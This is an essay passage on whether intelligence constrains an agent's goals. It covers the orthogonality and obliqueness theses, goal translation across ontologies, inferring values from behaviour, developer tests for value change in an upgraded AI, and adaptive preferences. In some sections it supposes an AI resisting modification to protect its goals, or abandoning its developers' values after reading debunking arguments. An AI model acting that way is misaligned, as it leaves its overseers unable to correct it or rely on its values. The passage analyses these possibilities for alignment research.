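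Armstrong's main argument starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is better than any other, up to a constant, at maximising whatever reward it receives. Any goal we can measure can supply the reward. AIXI is impossible to compute, so Armstrong imagines a similar super-agent with some goal G and asks it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G. If it succeeds, a highly intelligent real agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies this for some goal has to say that the super-agent must fail, and that a strongly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources couldn't build such a machine either.

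This argument has a gap, because the machine that best achieves G might not want G. An employer who wants a clean office hires cleaners who want wages. Armstrong's human society has the same problem, since he allows it to be motivated by a reward or a threat. But to use this gap, an opponent would have to name a goal that no highly intelligent agent could have for its own sake and explain what prevents it.

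Armstrong's argument about human-level AI is more direct. If a designer writes the utility function as a separate part of the program, anyone can replace it with another. Systems without such a part could at least have any goal that a human has ever had, including those of saints and serial killers. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents we could actually build. He concludes that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals, and he thinks the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning that they will have to work on the goals separately.

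### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor accepts that something like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser seems possible. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that all agents' goals converge as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into values that intelligence doesn't affect and beliefs that converge as it increases.

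Her first argument is that weak agents can't have fully consistent values, because ranking every option by expected utility in a complex world takes more computation than they have. Strong agents come closer to full consistency, and they have a reason to, since agents with inconsistent values can be money-pumped. So values and intelligence are correlated.

This is right about the form of an agent's values, but it barely constrains their content. The candidate with circular preferences could repair them in several ways, each ranking a different job first. A commenter also objected that an agent can have a goal without being able to compute how to achieve it, as people often do. Taylor replied that some values require a certain amount of intelligence, since an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs.

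Defenders of orthogonality can also say that circular preferences were never goals. A sceptic on the website Arbital thought this made the thesis hard to state precisely. If "goals" means whatever our present theories allow, better reasoning will probably rule out more of them. If it means whatever powerful agents can have, it is trivially true that powerful agents can have any goal.

Taylor's next argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that have not been proved or disproved. It runs a betting market in which a growing number of programs trade on the statements, and the market prices serve as probabilities. A theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. For some statements, no proof or disproof exists. Their probabilities could end up at various values, but trading keeps adjusting them to fit the market's other probabilities.

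Suppose we add a symbol for how good each outcome is, and the market gives an 80% chance to each of three claims: a forest is better than a meadow, a meadow is better than a lake, and a lake is better than a forest. At most two of these can be true. For each claim, a program can sell an 80-cent ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, collecting $2.40 and paying out no more than $2. As programs do this, at least one price falls, but no proof determines which. The market's probabilities about value change as it computes, and they needn't converge on a single answer.

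How much this proves depends on how the designer specifies the values. If she defines "better" as "having more trees", the market only estimates how many trees each place has, and the goal stays the same. The goal can change only where she left its meaning open. That may be the usual case for people and trained AI systems, since nobody has written down a full definition of what they value. But it isn't a reason to think that every possible agent must have goals that are partly undefined.

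Taylor also argues that a system searching through enough programs may find one that is a better agent than itself, which may take over and pursue different goals. A commenter was confident that designers could build defences against this. Taylor's other argument is that human brains don't seem to have separate parts for values and beliefs, and that talking about morality can change what people do. If values and beliefs are mixed in this way, there may be no fact about whether a person's values stayed the same while their beliefs improved.

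### When a goal refers to something that doesn't exist

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world and state its goals. When an agent learns better physics, its ontology may change, and it may have to restate its goals.

In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to store as much caloric as possible. The machine becomes smarter, studies physics and discovers that caloric does not exist.

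It might then want nothing. If it scores each plan by how much caloric the plan stores, every plan now scores zero, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Or it might look for the closest match to caloric in the new theory, but there are two candidates, heat and entropy. An object's entropy rises by Q/T when it takes in heat Q at absolute temperature T. In Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of steam engines, caloric passes through the engine without loss. In an ideal engine, this is true of entropy but not of heat.

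Suppose the machine can add 1,000 joules of heat to a furnace at 500 kelvin or 900 joules to a water tank at 300 kelvin. The furnace would gain more heat, but its entropy would rise by 1,000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin, while the tank's would rise by 900/300 = 3. A machine that reads "caloric" as heat will choose the furnace, and one that reads it as entropy will choose the tank. Learning more physics won't settle which reading to use, because both machines can agree on all the physics.

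If something about the original machine favoured one reading, its choice may reveal what it wanted all along. For example, it may always have measured its stores by how much ice they could melt, which depends on heat. If nothing favoured either reading, its choice adds something to its values. The same was true of the candidate who had never settled how much rank was worth to her.

The usual proposal for preserving an old goal is to translate the new description of the world back into the old terms and then apply the old utility function. This works if the new theory only adds detail. But Taylor points out that new theories in physics have done more than add detail to old ones, so the translation has to distort something. Finding the translation that distorts least would require a measure of distortion, and she thinks choosing that measure is more like having a preference than following a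 rule of reason.

One commenter replied that there may be a general method for translating goals between any two ontologies, and that the failure to find it so far is only weak evidence against it. Another defence is that the goal stays the same and the agent reinterprets it as faithfully as possible. This doesn't help much with caloric, because each reading is faithful to a different part of the old theory.

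Most goals probably won't fail as badly as this one. Paperclips still exist after an agent learns that they are made of atoms. But there may be borderline cases. The sceptic on Arbital asked whether a paperclip maximiser might stretch the definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

### Noticing that two cases are alike

Taylor also argues that agents who think more notice more symmetries between the things they value and adjust their values to fit. Someone who would rescue a child drowning in front of them may come to think distance makes no moral difference and start giving money to save children abroad. Taylor finds it hard to describe this as learning new facts while keeping the same values.

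But noticing a symmetry isn't always enough to change someone's mind. Parfit's man knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary part of the calendar, and he still doesn't care about next Tuesday's pain. He would change his mind only if he cared about treating similar cases alike. If he already does, the change reveals that value. People who have thought a lot about ethics are more likely to accept conclusions of this kind, but people who like impartial arguments may also be more likely to study ethics.

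Taylor guesses that values are only about 3 degrees away from being fully determined by intelligence, though she admits it is unclear what that number measures. A commenter guessed 60. Taylor's arguments are good reasons to doubt that values and intelligence are completely independent. But they don't support a figure as low as 3, because many different rankings are consistent, the concept of caloric has at least two successors, and an agent can notice a symmetry without caring about it.

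### Would a smarter agent become more moral?

Some people expect intelligence to push values in a particular direction. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than us at almost everything, including ethical reasoning. On this view, it would see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and choose a better goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that understanding ethics isn't the same as caring about it. An AI that wants only to win at Go could work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments or leave less pleasure in the world. Neither would give it a reason not to kill them, because neither affects how many games it wins.

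Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon can be right only if three things are true: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (cognitivism, in his sense), and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave each an even chance, independent of the others, would give all three together one chance in eight. Even if all three were true, humans might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, an AI that followed it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

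The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its real goal was never to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of what is in dispute. Another problem is that if we can always explain a change of goal by supposing a deeper goal behind it, nothing could count as a change of final goal.

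At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also considers how an agent's goal might change over time. If orthogonality holds in a strong sense, the agent could settle on almost any goal. If all agents converge on an objective morality, it could settle on only one. There might also be a moderate number of goals that agents settle on, in which case developers would need to start an AI near a good one.

Evidence from people does little to settle the question. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) sets out the intuition that smarter people should also be better at moral reasoning, and mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists scientists who are counterexamples to the intuition, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological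 warfare programme. Great scientists also have human brains and upbringings, which may explain their morals better than their intelligence does. Our intuitions about machines may also be unreliable. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found in experiments that people tend to infer moral motives from a machine's intelligence.

Scott Sumner's optimism is based on a historical trend towards more ethical behaviour. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, divides it into two claims. The first is that the future will belong to agents that cooperate, partly because they have an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. McCluskey thinks this is more than 90% likely. He is less confident in the second, that they will cooperate with us. We judge whether our moral circle has improved by our current standards, so a passing fashion would look like progress.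 He also thinks that people treat chickens better mainly when they can afford to, and that becoming more intelligent has made little difference.

McCluskey's second doubt seems more serious, because cooperation can be just a good plan. A company may treat its suppliers well for decades without caring about them, and stop when it no longer needs them.

McCluskey's *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025) discusses a later, fuller version of Sumner's view. Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected standard moral realism, in holding that moral claims can be true only relative to a society and its history. Sumner also suggests that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. For example, an AI built by Nazis would have more empathy for Jews if they failed to give it their values than if they succeeded. That is plausible, but it shows only that failing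 to copy terrible values can turn out well. An AI that failed to copy decent values might be worse than its makers.

### Selection for wanting intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence itself will tend to win. It still accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make agents kind.

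A paperclip maximiser is at a disadvantage in such a contest because it has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, resist modifications that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that care only about becoming more capable. The essay also points to humans, whose drives became more general as we applied more intelligence to them. Evolution gave us an urge to explore the next valley, and we ended up mapping the radiation left over from the early universe.

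An obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources for as long as that helps, and make the paperclips later. The essay accepts this but argues that even a small disadvantage is likely to matter under competition. Suppose that 90 agents want paperclips and 10 want intelligence, and that the first group grows by 9% a round and the second by 10%. After 241 rounds, the agents that want intelligence are in the majority. Selection has changed which values are common, but no agent has changed its own values, so the argument applies less to a single AI system that becomes smarter.

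The argument also depends on the competition lasting. If a paperclip maximiser defeats all its rivals in round 50, the agents that want intelligence never catch up. The essay calls this the strongest objection and replies that even an agent without rivals would have to keep thinking hard to stay in control. But the need to stay in control gives the winner a reason to use its intelligence, not to start wanting it for its own sake.

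Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might beat a few very clever ones. Another argued that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. In the end, the winners might be something like locusts, just smart enough to spread. Defenders replied that intelligence also helps agents get energy, as humans have shown. Either side can be right, depending on whether new resources remain that only a smarter agent can reach.

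The essay lists findings that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training targets through major changes in ontology, or self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they inherit.

### An argument that could overturn an agent's values

A capable agent might also revise its values because of an argument against them. Dale and Saad (2024) examine a kind of argument that could have this effect in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

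In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of a pill of this kind. The reasoning is that natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true, so our values are unjustified. Some of these arguments target particular values. The philosopher François Jaquet, for example, argues that we favour our own species because of our tribal instincts. Others, such as Sharon Street's, target all our values.

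Suppose an AI starts with its developers' values, finds Jaquet's argument convincing, and stops giving humans priority over other animals. It then notices that concern for friends and family may also come from tribal instincts, and it drops that concern too. Philosophers disagree about whether debunking arguments work, but Dale and Saad point out that an AI could change its values in response to a bad argument as well as a good one.

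They don't think developers can easily prevent this. The premises are scattered through any large body of text, and a capable system with internet access could find them anyway. If it discovered that someone had hidden them, it might conclude that the arguments must be good. Training it to accept every debunking argument would quickly destroy the values its developers wanted, but if they trained it to accept only the good ones, it could learn the wrong rule for telling good arguments from bad ones.

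But such an argument works only on some agents. The pill matters to you because you want your beliefs about baobabs to be true. An AI that simply wants paperclips doesn't think paperclips are objectively valuable, so learning that it wants them because of an accident in its training gives it nothing to correct. The argument is much more dangerous for an AI that wants to do what is right and has relied on its developers' values as a guide. If it gives up those values, it may behave completely differently, even though its final goal hasn't changed.

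## Can an observer tell a revealed value from a new one?

If an AI drops its developers' values after reading philosophy, the developers will see only that it behaves differently. They have to infer from its behavior whether its final goal has changed too.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. R assigns a number to how much the agent values each action in each situation, and p turns R into behaviour. The planner covers everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as skill, haste, bias and false beliefs. The observer sees the behaviour, p(R), and wants to know R. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and being asked for one of them. It could be 3 if the other is 4, −3 if the other is −4, or any other number except zero.

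Watching the agent for longer doesn't help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any goals can fit any behaviour holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour. A wrong guess can do serious harm. Whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf, some reward function fits the evidence and makes that help at least half as harmful as the worst possible help.

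### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right pair.

Two opposite explanations fit the moves of a chess player who always finds the best one. The obvious explanation is that she wants to win and is good at getting what she wants, but she could also want to lose and be perfectly bad at it. In the first case, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and she picks the move with the highest expected value. In the second, those values are swapped and she picks the move with the lowest. For any reward function R, a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R make exactly the same moves, and their programs differ by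 little more than two minus signs. The same is true of a mediocre player, since any planner has a counterpart that treats every reward as its opposite.

Some of the simplest explanations are even sillier. Perhaps the player wants nothing and just happens to make these moves, or perhaps she values each move for its own sake. Either explanation needs little more than a description of what she does. An explanation we would accept has to say which biases she has and how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of a person would need many facts of this kind, so it would probably be longer than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conclusion but don't prove it. They also find that counting a program's running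 time as well as its length makes no difference.

People can often work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observing behaviour. One might be that a person who keeps winning at chess probably doesn't hate winning. These assumptions work well for judging other people, but we have less reason to trust them for judging a machine.

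### Trading beliefs against values

A poker player has a full house. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These explanations give her opposite values and opposite beliefs about who will win.

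Armstrong and Mindermann, who give this example, suggest looking inside the player. If she were a computer program, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half. Then she seems to want money. If she instead estimates the chance from her opponent's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want him. But this method works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

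Beliefs and values can also offset each other by degrees. Nora runs a market stall and has to stock either umbrellas or sandwiches. Umbrellas are worth 6 to her if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Sandwiches are worth 2 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry. She thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, so the expected utility is 3 for umbrellas and 2.5 for sandwiches. She therefore stocks umbrellas.

Ruth has the stall next door. She thinks rain has a probability of 2/3, but she cares only half as much as Nora about what she sells on a wet day. In the rain, umbrellas are worth 3 to her and sandwiches 1. Her values for a dry day are the same as Nora's. Her expected utility is 2 for umbrellas and 5/3 for sandwiches, so she stocks umbrellas too. In general, we can multiply the probability of a possible world by any positive number and divide the utilities in that world by the same number. After we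 rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, every option's expected utility has changed by the same proportion (here, to 2/3 of Nora's), so the agent makes the same choice. This is one reason that supporters of the obliqueness thesis doubt that values and beliefs can be cleanly separated.

Now suppose that the true chance of rain is 1/2, and that both women become good enough at forecasting to see this.

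| Seller | Chance she gives to rain | Umbrellas | Sandwiches | What she stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, before and after | 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 | Umbrellas |
| Ruth, before | 2/3 | 2 | 1.67 | Umbrellas |
| Ruth, after | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | Sandwiches |

Ruth switches to sandwiches although her values haven't changed. An observer who assumed that everyone cares equally about wet and dry days would have thought she was like Nora and expected better forecasting to make no difference to her. When she switched, he might well have concluded that her values had changed.

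### Which habits are limits and which are values?

A natural way to find out what a bounded agent really wants is to imagine it without its bounds. This requires first deciding which of its habits are bounds.

Suppose an investor turns down every trade that offers an even chance of gaining £200 or losing £100, although each would earn her £50 on average. Perhaps she only wants money but finds odds confusing, so she follows a rule of never risking a loss. If she gets better at reasoning, she will drop the rule and start accepting. Or perhaps she minds losses for their own sake, so that losing a pound is 2.5 times as bad for her as gaining one is good. Each trade is then worth (200 − 250)/2 = −25 to her, and she will keep refusing however well she reasons.

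If she starts accepting after a course in statistics, her acceptance reveals an old value only if her caution was a limit. If her caution was itself a value, then her values have changed. An adviser who builds an "improved" model of her also has to decide which it was. If he removes her caution as a bias when she really did mind losses, his model misrepresents her values.

Offering her 100 such trades as a package might narrow down the explanations. The package would earn £5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. If she accepts it but still refuses single trades, she can evidently handle odds and minds only an overall loss. If she refuses the package, she may be following her crude rule, or she may mind each losing trade separately, in which case the package is worth −2,500 to her.

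Varying the difficulty of a choice while keeping the stakes the same can also help. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find but no farther away, the agent goes to the blue one. It is reasonable to think the agent still prefers the orange star but can't find it. It could also dislike searching, but in either case a hint about where to turn should send it to the orange star.

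### Inferring values by making assumptions

Researchers who infer values from behaviour have to assume something about the agent's limits. The standard assumption, that the agent does what is best for it apart from random mistakes, can be good enough for some uses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of this work in economics and machine learning, reports that a model of travellers' preferences based on 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a route planner only has to serve travellers roughly as they are, not predict what they would want if they were much cleverer. Rawat and Rust find little research on agents with limited reasoning, or on whether poor choices come from an inability to find the best option or from false beliefs.

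An observer who assumes a specific weakness instead of random mistakes can reach the opposite conclusion about an agent's values. Evans and colleagues considered an agent that ate at a doughnut shop twice and once took a longer route to eat at a vegetarian cafe. A method that ignored temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as a mistake. Their own method, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought it preferred the cafe. This is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points and matching human opinion doesn't show that the method was right.

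Jacob and colleagues built the agents themselves, so they could check the values they inferred against the true ones. Five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The researchers' method had to infer how far each agent looked ahead and how much it valued each exit. It recovered the planning limits almost perfectly and predicted the agents' next moves 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a method that assumed random mistakes. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits, so the method was worse at inferring values than planning limits, even with the right model of those limits.

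The same researchers also studied human chess games. The amount of planning they inferred rose with a player's rating and with the time allowed, as expected, but their method correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8% for the best existing approach. They assumed that every player wanted to win, so the study doesn't test whether the method can separate values from limits.

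In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulate an agent that sees an object at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and has to remember it to know which arm to enter. If the agent forgets, it may go the wrong way, and an observer could think that it wanted to. Their method worked out how forgetful the agent was from fewer than 100 steps. But they had built the general form of the forgetting and the rules of the maze into the method. They had also calculated in advance how agents with different memories would act, which requires knowing the agents' goal. The method therefore finds an agent's limits only once its goal is known, and the developers of a changed AI would need to use known limits to find the goal.

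An observer can also learn more by choosing the right decisions to watch. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that preferences are easier to identify when the person deciding is less sure of the facts, and that with enough uncertainty they can be identified even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance that they are ill is above 20%. She must consider a missed illness four times as bad as a needless treatment. If all her patients were obviously ill or obviously well, we couldn't learn this from her decisions.

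### Watching an agent that is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the problem of a changed AI. Most earlier methods assume that the agent's way of choosing stays fixed. In this paper, the agent improves as the observer watches, like someone who tries various kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

If we assume only that the viewer eventually does about as well as she would by always making the best choice, we can learn which kind of film she likes best but not how much she likes the others. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers may like comedies nearly as much or may hate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating how much a viewer values each kind, there is some learner who fits this assumption but for whom the method's average error never shrinks to zero.

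We can learn more if we assume that she chooses films by the same rule as Alice and Beth, with a probability proportional to e^(α × value), where α is her reliability. Suppose she watches thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%. The ratio is about 2.7, or roughly e, so thrillers are worth 1/α more to her than comedies. That difference is 1 if α is 1, and 0.5 if α is 2. If we misjudge her reliability, we will also misjudge how much more she values thrillers.

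That is a mild case of a general problem. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a method that assumes the wrong model of behaviour almost always infers the wrong reward function. One alternative is to learn the model from examples in which the agent's goals are already known. But someone has to label the goals in those examples, and this reintroduces the normative assumptions.

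Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the viewer's reward function stays the same while she learns, which is their most important assumption for the question of whether values change. As with Simon's cheese, she might be discovering a taste or acquiring one. We can't tell which from their method, because it treats her values as fixed either way.

Even a correct list of preferences may mix values with plans. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. A method that records only how much she likes each outcome will find that she values vaccination but miss the reason. If she later learned that this year's vaccine didn't work and skipped it, the method would seem to show a change in her values.

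### Three tests

Unlike someone watching a film fan, the developers of an AI system can keep a copy of the weaker system. This lets them run three tests, each with weaknesses.

**One test is to give the weaker agent more time.** If it then makes the choice that the stronger version makes at once, the stronger version probably didn't need a new value to make it. The house dealer who takes $16,000 could spend an afternoon doing the calculation and find that he should hold out for $22,750.

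The test can fail in both directions. A weaker agent may lack a concept it needs, and then more time won't help, just as a week alone with a calculus problem doesn't help someone who has never heard of calculus. Thinking for a long time might also change what the agent wants, and then the two versions would agree because both had changed.

Extrapolating from what the weaker agent did in the past isn't enough either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments have worked. Treatment A has worked for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. Then patients start taking another drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs about causes would fit all the AI's past data. On one, B will now work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. On the other,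 A will work for 80% and B for 40%. The AI has the same goal in both cases, but an observer can't tell from its record which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out some choices, more easily when the new situation was common in the past. Otherwise, the developers would have to test the weaker copy on the new case. If the two versions then choose differently, the cause may still be a difference in beliefs rather than values.

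Developers could test whether a value is new by making copies of the agent more capable in different ways. One copy could get more computation, another better tools and a third further training. If all three make the same new choice, it is less likely that one particular method added the value. If they disagree, at least one method may have added something. The candidate with circular preferences, whose favourite job depended on which pair she considered first, would fail this test.

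Agreement is weaker evidence if the routes have something in common. Children from three schools may all become patriotic because the schools use the same textbooks, not because the children were patriots to begin with. The copies may also agree only about plans, not values, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather money or information. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because one copy may have made a mistake.

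Developers could describe the later choice and the reasons for it to the earlier agent, either before the upgrade or using a saved copy, and ask whether it endorses the change. If it replies that it would have made the same choice had it thought of it, that is some evidence of a revealed value. But people also endorse real changes in their values, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to love it. An agent may also reject an accurate account of what it wants because it doesn't understand the account or doesn't like it. So the test measures whether the agent approves of the change, which may matter in its own right but doesn't establish whether its values stayed the same.

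People's answers to such questions are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people for the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Their subjects disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. In other research, the order of the questions affected what people said about their values, and people were partly blind to their own biases.

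An AI's answers could depend on wording and order in the same way, so developers would have to ask in several ways and check whether the answers stayed the same. They would also have to avoid persuading the AI while questioning it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system showing people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they really like the product. A developer who talks the old version of an AI into approving of the new one could make the same mistake.

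## If an agent had accepted bad terms, does its later refusal show what it really wanted?

The house dealer has a debt due on Friday and sells for $16,000 because he would otherwise default. A year later, with the debt paid off, he turns the same buyer away. We learn almost nothing new about his values from this refusal. He always wanted a higher price and knew it, and he can now wait for one, even if his reasoning hasn't improved.

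But suppose he had been in debt for twenty years. Over time he stopped thinking of $16,000 as a bad price, and would have told anyone who asked that he was content with it. Then he paid off his debts, and after a few months he started refusing that price. He may have wanted more the whole time and avoided thinking about it. Or he may have stopped wanting more, and then started again.

### The fox and the grapes

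Philosophers call the dealer's contentment an adaptive preference. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the typical case as one in which people scale back their desires to fit what is probable or at least possible. The standard example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used it in the early 1980s against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

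The fox in the fable comes to believe that the grapes are sour. He still likes sweet grapes as much as before, so tasting one would correct him. If he had instead stopped liking sweetness, he could eat a grape, agree that it was sweet, and still not want more.

Elster suggested that adaptation, unlike learning, tends to reverse when the options change back. If somebody lowers the branch and the fox wants grapes again, his dislike probably depended on the height of the branch. In that case the lower branch alone changed his preference. Making him smarter might not have, because he could have thought of better reasons why the grapes weren't worth having. The reversal shows that he was disposed to want grapes when he could reach them, but it doesn't prove that he wanted them while the branch was high.

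Elster thought that such preferences aren't autonomous, because they form without the person noticing. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) replies that many of them are fully rational, and that the agent's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. For example, a runner who injures her knee might take up swimming and come to prefer it, knowing why her tastes changed and glad that they did. If her knee heals and she goes back to running, we shouldn't conclude that she was fooling herself when she preferred swimming. But the dealer might also have approved of his contentment during his years of debt, and the debt may have shaped that approval too.

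### People who are content with very little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about people who have learned to expect little for themselves. One of Sen's examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. A widow who has always been tired may not know that she is anaemic. If a doctor tells her and she then demands treatment, she does so because she is better informed, and she probably already wanted to be well.

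Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked in a brick kiln in southern India. Women there carried bricks all their lives, while men could move up to better-paid work. Jayamma didn't protest and treated this as the way things were.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader objects that outsiders are too quick to attribute this kind of acceptance to distorted desires. Many such people are bargaining sensibly with the few options they have. Suppose a woman at a kiln earns 60 rupees a day while the men earn 100. If she complains, she will either get 100 or lose her job and have to live on 20. With a 10% chance of success, complaining is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 rupees a day on average, so she says nothing. Then the women form a union, and her chance of success rises to 60%. Complaining is now worth 68, so she complains. She knew what she was worth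 all along and reasoned equally well both times, so an observer who thought she had only just realised it would be mistaken.

Other workers might come to complain for different reasons. One assumes that women can't mould bricks because she has never seen a woman do it, so she needs information. Another believes in equal pay for equal work but has never applied the principle to herself. She needs to think it through, and her complaint would then reveal a value she already held. A third believes that men should earn more whatever work they do. She could know all the facts, reason flawlessly and have a strong union behind her, and still not mind earning less. If she began to mind, that would look much more like a new value.

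Since behaviour alone doesn't distinguish these women, writers on deprivation usually add a view about what is good for people. Khader reserves the term for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that they would probably give up in better conditions. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, explains that Sen and Nussbaum's approach counts what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. A person can have good reason to value something and still not value it, so adding a view about what is good for people doesn't tell us what the third worker wanted, though it may be the right way to decide whom to help.

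### What you would want if you knew everything

Another approach is to try to get the standard from the agent. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Better information often seems to improve desires. In an example from Loeb (1995), someone wants to see a man hanged, then learns that he is the defence attorney, not the accused.

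The philosopher Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive if they repeatedly and vividly thought about the relevant facts, with nobody praising or blaming them. A fear of all dogs that began with one bite in childhood might not survive. Peter Railton's similar account, which Loeb quotes, defines a person's good as what a fully informed version of him "would want himself to want, or to pursue" in his actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

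The informed Lonnie is choosing for the actual Lonnie, not himself. He doesn't need a leaflet about dehydration, because he already knows what it says, but he would want the actual Lonnie to read it.

For the same reason, an agent that accepts bad terms may still accept them when fully informed. A fully informed kiln worker with a 10% chance of success would still want her actual self to keep quiet. To find out whether she minds the terms, we would also have to ask what she would choose with better options.

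Lonnie's case is easy because he wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. Railton adds that facts about the actual Lonnie, such as the state of his body, explain why his informed self would want him to drink fluids. But if full information made him want, for its own sake, something he had never cared about, that thing might be good for him without being a value he already had.

### Can the ideal self speak for the actual one?

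Norlin (1995) calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor" in a review of Rosati (1995), *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Rosati considers choices such as whether to live a religious or a secular life. Whichever we choose, we will come to value some of what it contains, and she asks how we are to compare the loves and hates of the different people we would become. An advisor who had taken in everything about both lives might be a different person again, and it is unclear why anyone should defer to that advisor's tastes.

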